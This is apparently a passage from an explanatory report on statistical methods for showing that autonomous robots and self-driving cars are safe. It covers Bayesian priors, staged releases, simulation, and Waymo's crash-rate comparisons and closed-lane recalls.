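C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

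In this worst case, a system that meets the goal only just meets it, and one that misses it has a rate just above p, where a clean record is least informative.

Suppose the invented fleet's engineers aimed for one failure in 100 million crossings, and the operator wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. If the operator starts out 90% confident that the engineers met their goal, about 755,000 crossings without a failure are enough. If the operator starts out only 10% confident, it needs about 5.2 million, which is more than the rule of three requires. Even 755,000 crossings would take a single robot just over four years.

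Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for deaths in self-driving cars. Their method requires 69 million miles if there is 90% prior confidence that the cars meet the engineering goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if there is 10%. RAND's figure is 275 million. The method can't support any claim stricter than that goal, however many miles the cars drive without a death.

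It can also carry evidence over to an updated system. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million. At 80% it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's failure rate but has only a weaker belief that the new one is probably no worse.

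Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the approach to a change of season. They criticise the common practice of either reusing old evidence in full or discarding it. In their numerical example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as more winter scenarios are added. The example keeps the software fixed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

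An obvious objection is that the result depends on the prior confidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of the 2020 paper, concedes this and adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. For a fleet with on-device checks, the operator could base the prior on verification of the monitor and on the record of similar verified systems. A 90% prior for a large neural network alone would be much harder to defend. The formula also assumes independent trials, so it does not account for a shared fault.

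### Staged release and stopping rules

The rule of three also gives a bound for each stage of a release that starts with a few robots. For the invented fleet's next planner, a release without violations might look like this:

| Stage (three days each) | Robots | Clean crossings in total | Bound supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 330,000 | 1 in 110,000 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3,330,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

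After the first stage, the true failure rate could still be one in 10,000, which would cause about 30 violations in the 300,000 crossings of the second stage. If each stage only doubled the total number of crossings, then by the same reasoning each stage could cause about three violations, but the operator would need about seven stages to get from 30,000 crossings to three million.

A stopping rule, such as withdrawing the new version after the first violation, reduces the expected harm further. To cover robots that are offline at the time, the operator can make permission to use the new version a lease that expires unless renewed.

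The operator has to set the rule in advance and count every attempt. Suppose the true violation rate is one in a million crossings, and the operator restarts the count after every violation. Each attempt has a 5% chance of producing three million clean crossings by luck, so ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one such run. The operator could then present that run as evidence for a rate below one in a million.

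Salako and Muhammad describe earlier work by Bishop and colleagues that links staged deployment to conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor calculates a lower bound on the chance of getting through the next period without a failure, and the company increases the fleet's exposure as that bound rises. Kalra and Paddock also recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence arrives.

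All these schemes assume that the early robots meet the same conditions as the later ones. If the first 20 work in a quiet suburb, their record is weak evidence of how later robots will perform in the station square. If a fault appears on only one day in 1,000, a nine-day release has a 99% chance of missing it.

### Simulation

Simulation lets engineers create rare situations as often as they like. They can then weight each result by how often the situation occurs:

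P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

Suppose one crossing in 10,000 leads to a street closed for works. If the planner handles 30,000 varied simulated closures without a mistake, the rule of three puts its failure rate at closures at no more than one in 10,000. Closures then contribute at most one failure per 100 million crossings. The fleet would need about 300 million real crossings to meet 30,000 closures.

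The result is only as reliable as the simulation. If the simulated barriers are always clean and upright, the result is little evidence of how a device will handle a muddy barrier lying on its side. The engineers also have to know how often each situation occurs, and they can't simulate one nobody has thought of.

Waymo has driven too few miles to study fatal crashes directly, so it has used simulation. It reconstructed crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with its software. According to the company, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The simulations are useful evidence about known types of crash, but they can't reveal new types that the software might cause.

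### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's public safety data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The table shows crashes with any injury per million miles.

| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's rate | Human benchmark | Reduction |
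|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate is similar everywhere, so the differences in the last column come mainly from the human benchmark. Waymo builds this benchmark from police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also corrects for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, nobody reports to the police. If the correction divides the reported number by 0.68, the overall reduction without it would still be about 74%, compared with 82%.

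Waymo's figures in the comparison come from crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. They include every crash in which someone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. Waymo publishes the data so that other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, did its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles. Its researchers judged which incidents an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% lower rate. Waymo's rate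 of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

The institute's results varied more between cities. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. The analysis was independent, but it relied on reports and mileage that the company supplied. The researchers could not calculate a rate for other companies because those companies do not have to disclose their driverless mileage.

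Critics also object that the benchmark, average human traffic, includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show how well automatic emergency braking works (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026). Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addressed this in a study of insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

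Waymo acknowledges that its record is still too short to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would have died in 271 million miles of human driving. Waymo's cars have been involved in at least one fatal crash. *Data*, an Arizona news article, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled.

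Waymo also combines the miles driven by all its software and hardware versions, because separating them would make the statistics less precise. A bad release can therefore go unnoticed in the total. Suppose the latest version drove the last 10 million miles with three times the average injury rate. It would have caused about 20 injury crashes instead of 7, but the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.72 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 81%. Waymo could detect the change by examining those 10 million miles separately. The company says it assesses each release before deployment by other methods, which it describes in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

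### A good average alongside repeated breaches

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026, and the company recalled its fleet twice as a result. These entries are compatible with Waymo's good safety record, because that record doesn't measure whether the cars stay out of closed lanes.

The comparison counts only crashes, and Waymo says none of the autumn entries caused one. It also excludes freeways. Waymo's recall report lists six entries into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix in April, but the federal crash data contained no Phoenix incident related to freeway construction, according to *Data*. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching anything doesn't affect the injury rate either. Koopman has argued that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, Infobae reports.

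If each of the eleven autumn entries had injured someone, the harm to road crews would have been severe, but Waymo's injury-crash rate over the 40 days that contained them would still have been about 70% below the human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, its cars would drive about 23 million miles in that time, and at their usual rate they would have about 15 injury crashes. Eleven more would bring the total to 26, or about 1.15 per million miles.

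The change in crashes also varies by type. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of automated driving systems, points out that a type of crash that falls by more than the total becomes a smaller share of all crashes. Rear-end crashes fell by less than the total, so they make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the benchmark.

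To assess a boundary, an operator must divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities for one. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a poor result if the cars had approached 100 closed lanes and a much better one if they had approached 100,000. The operator can't use miles driven instead, because most miles include no lane closure.

The same problem limits what the invented fleet's records can prove about Rule 3. Suppose its robots together approach a closed street 100 times a day. After 30 days without a violation, the records contain 3,000 clean approaches, enough to support a bound of one failure in 1,000 approaches. A bound of one in a million would take 30,000 days, or about 82 years, even if the operator may combine the records of all 2,000 robots and nothing changes in the meantime.
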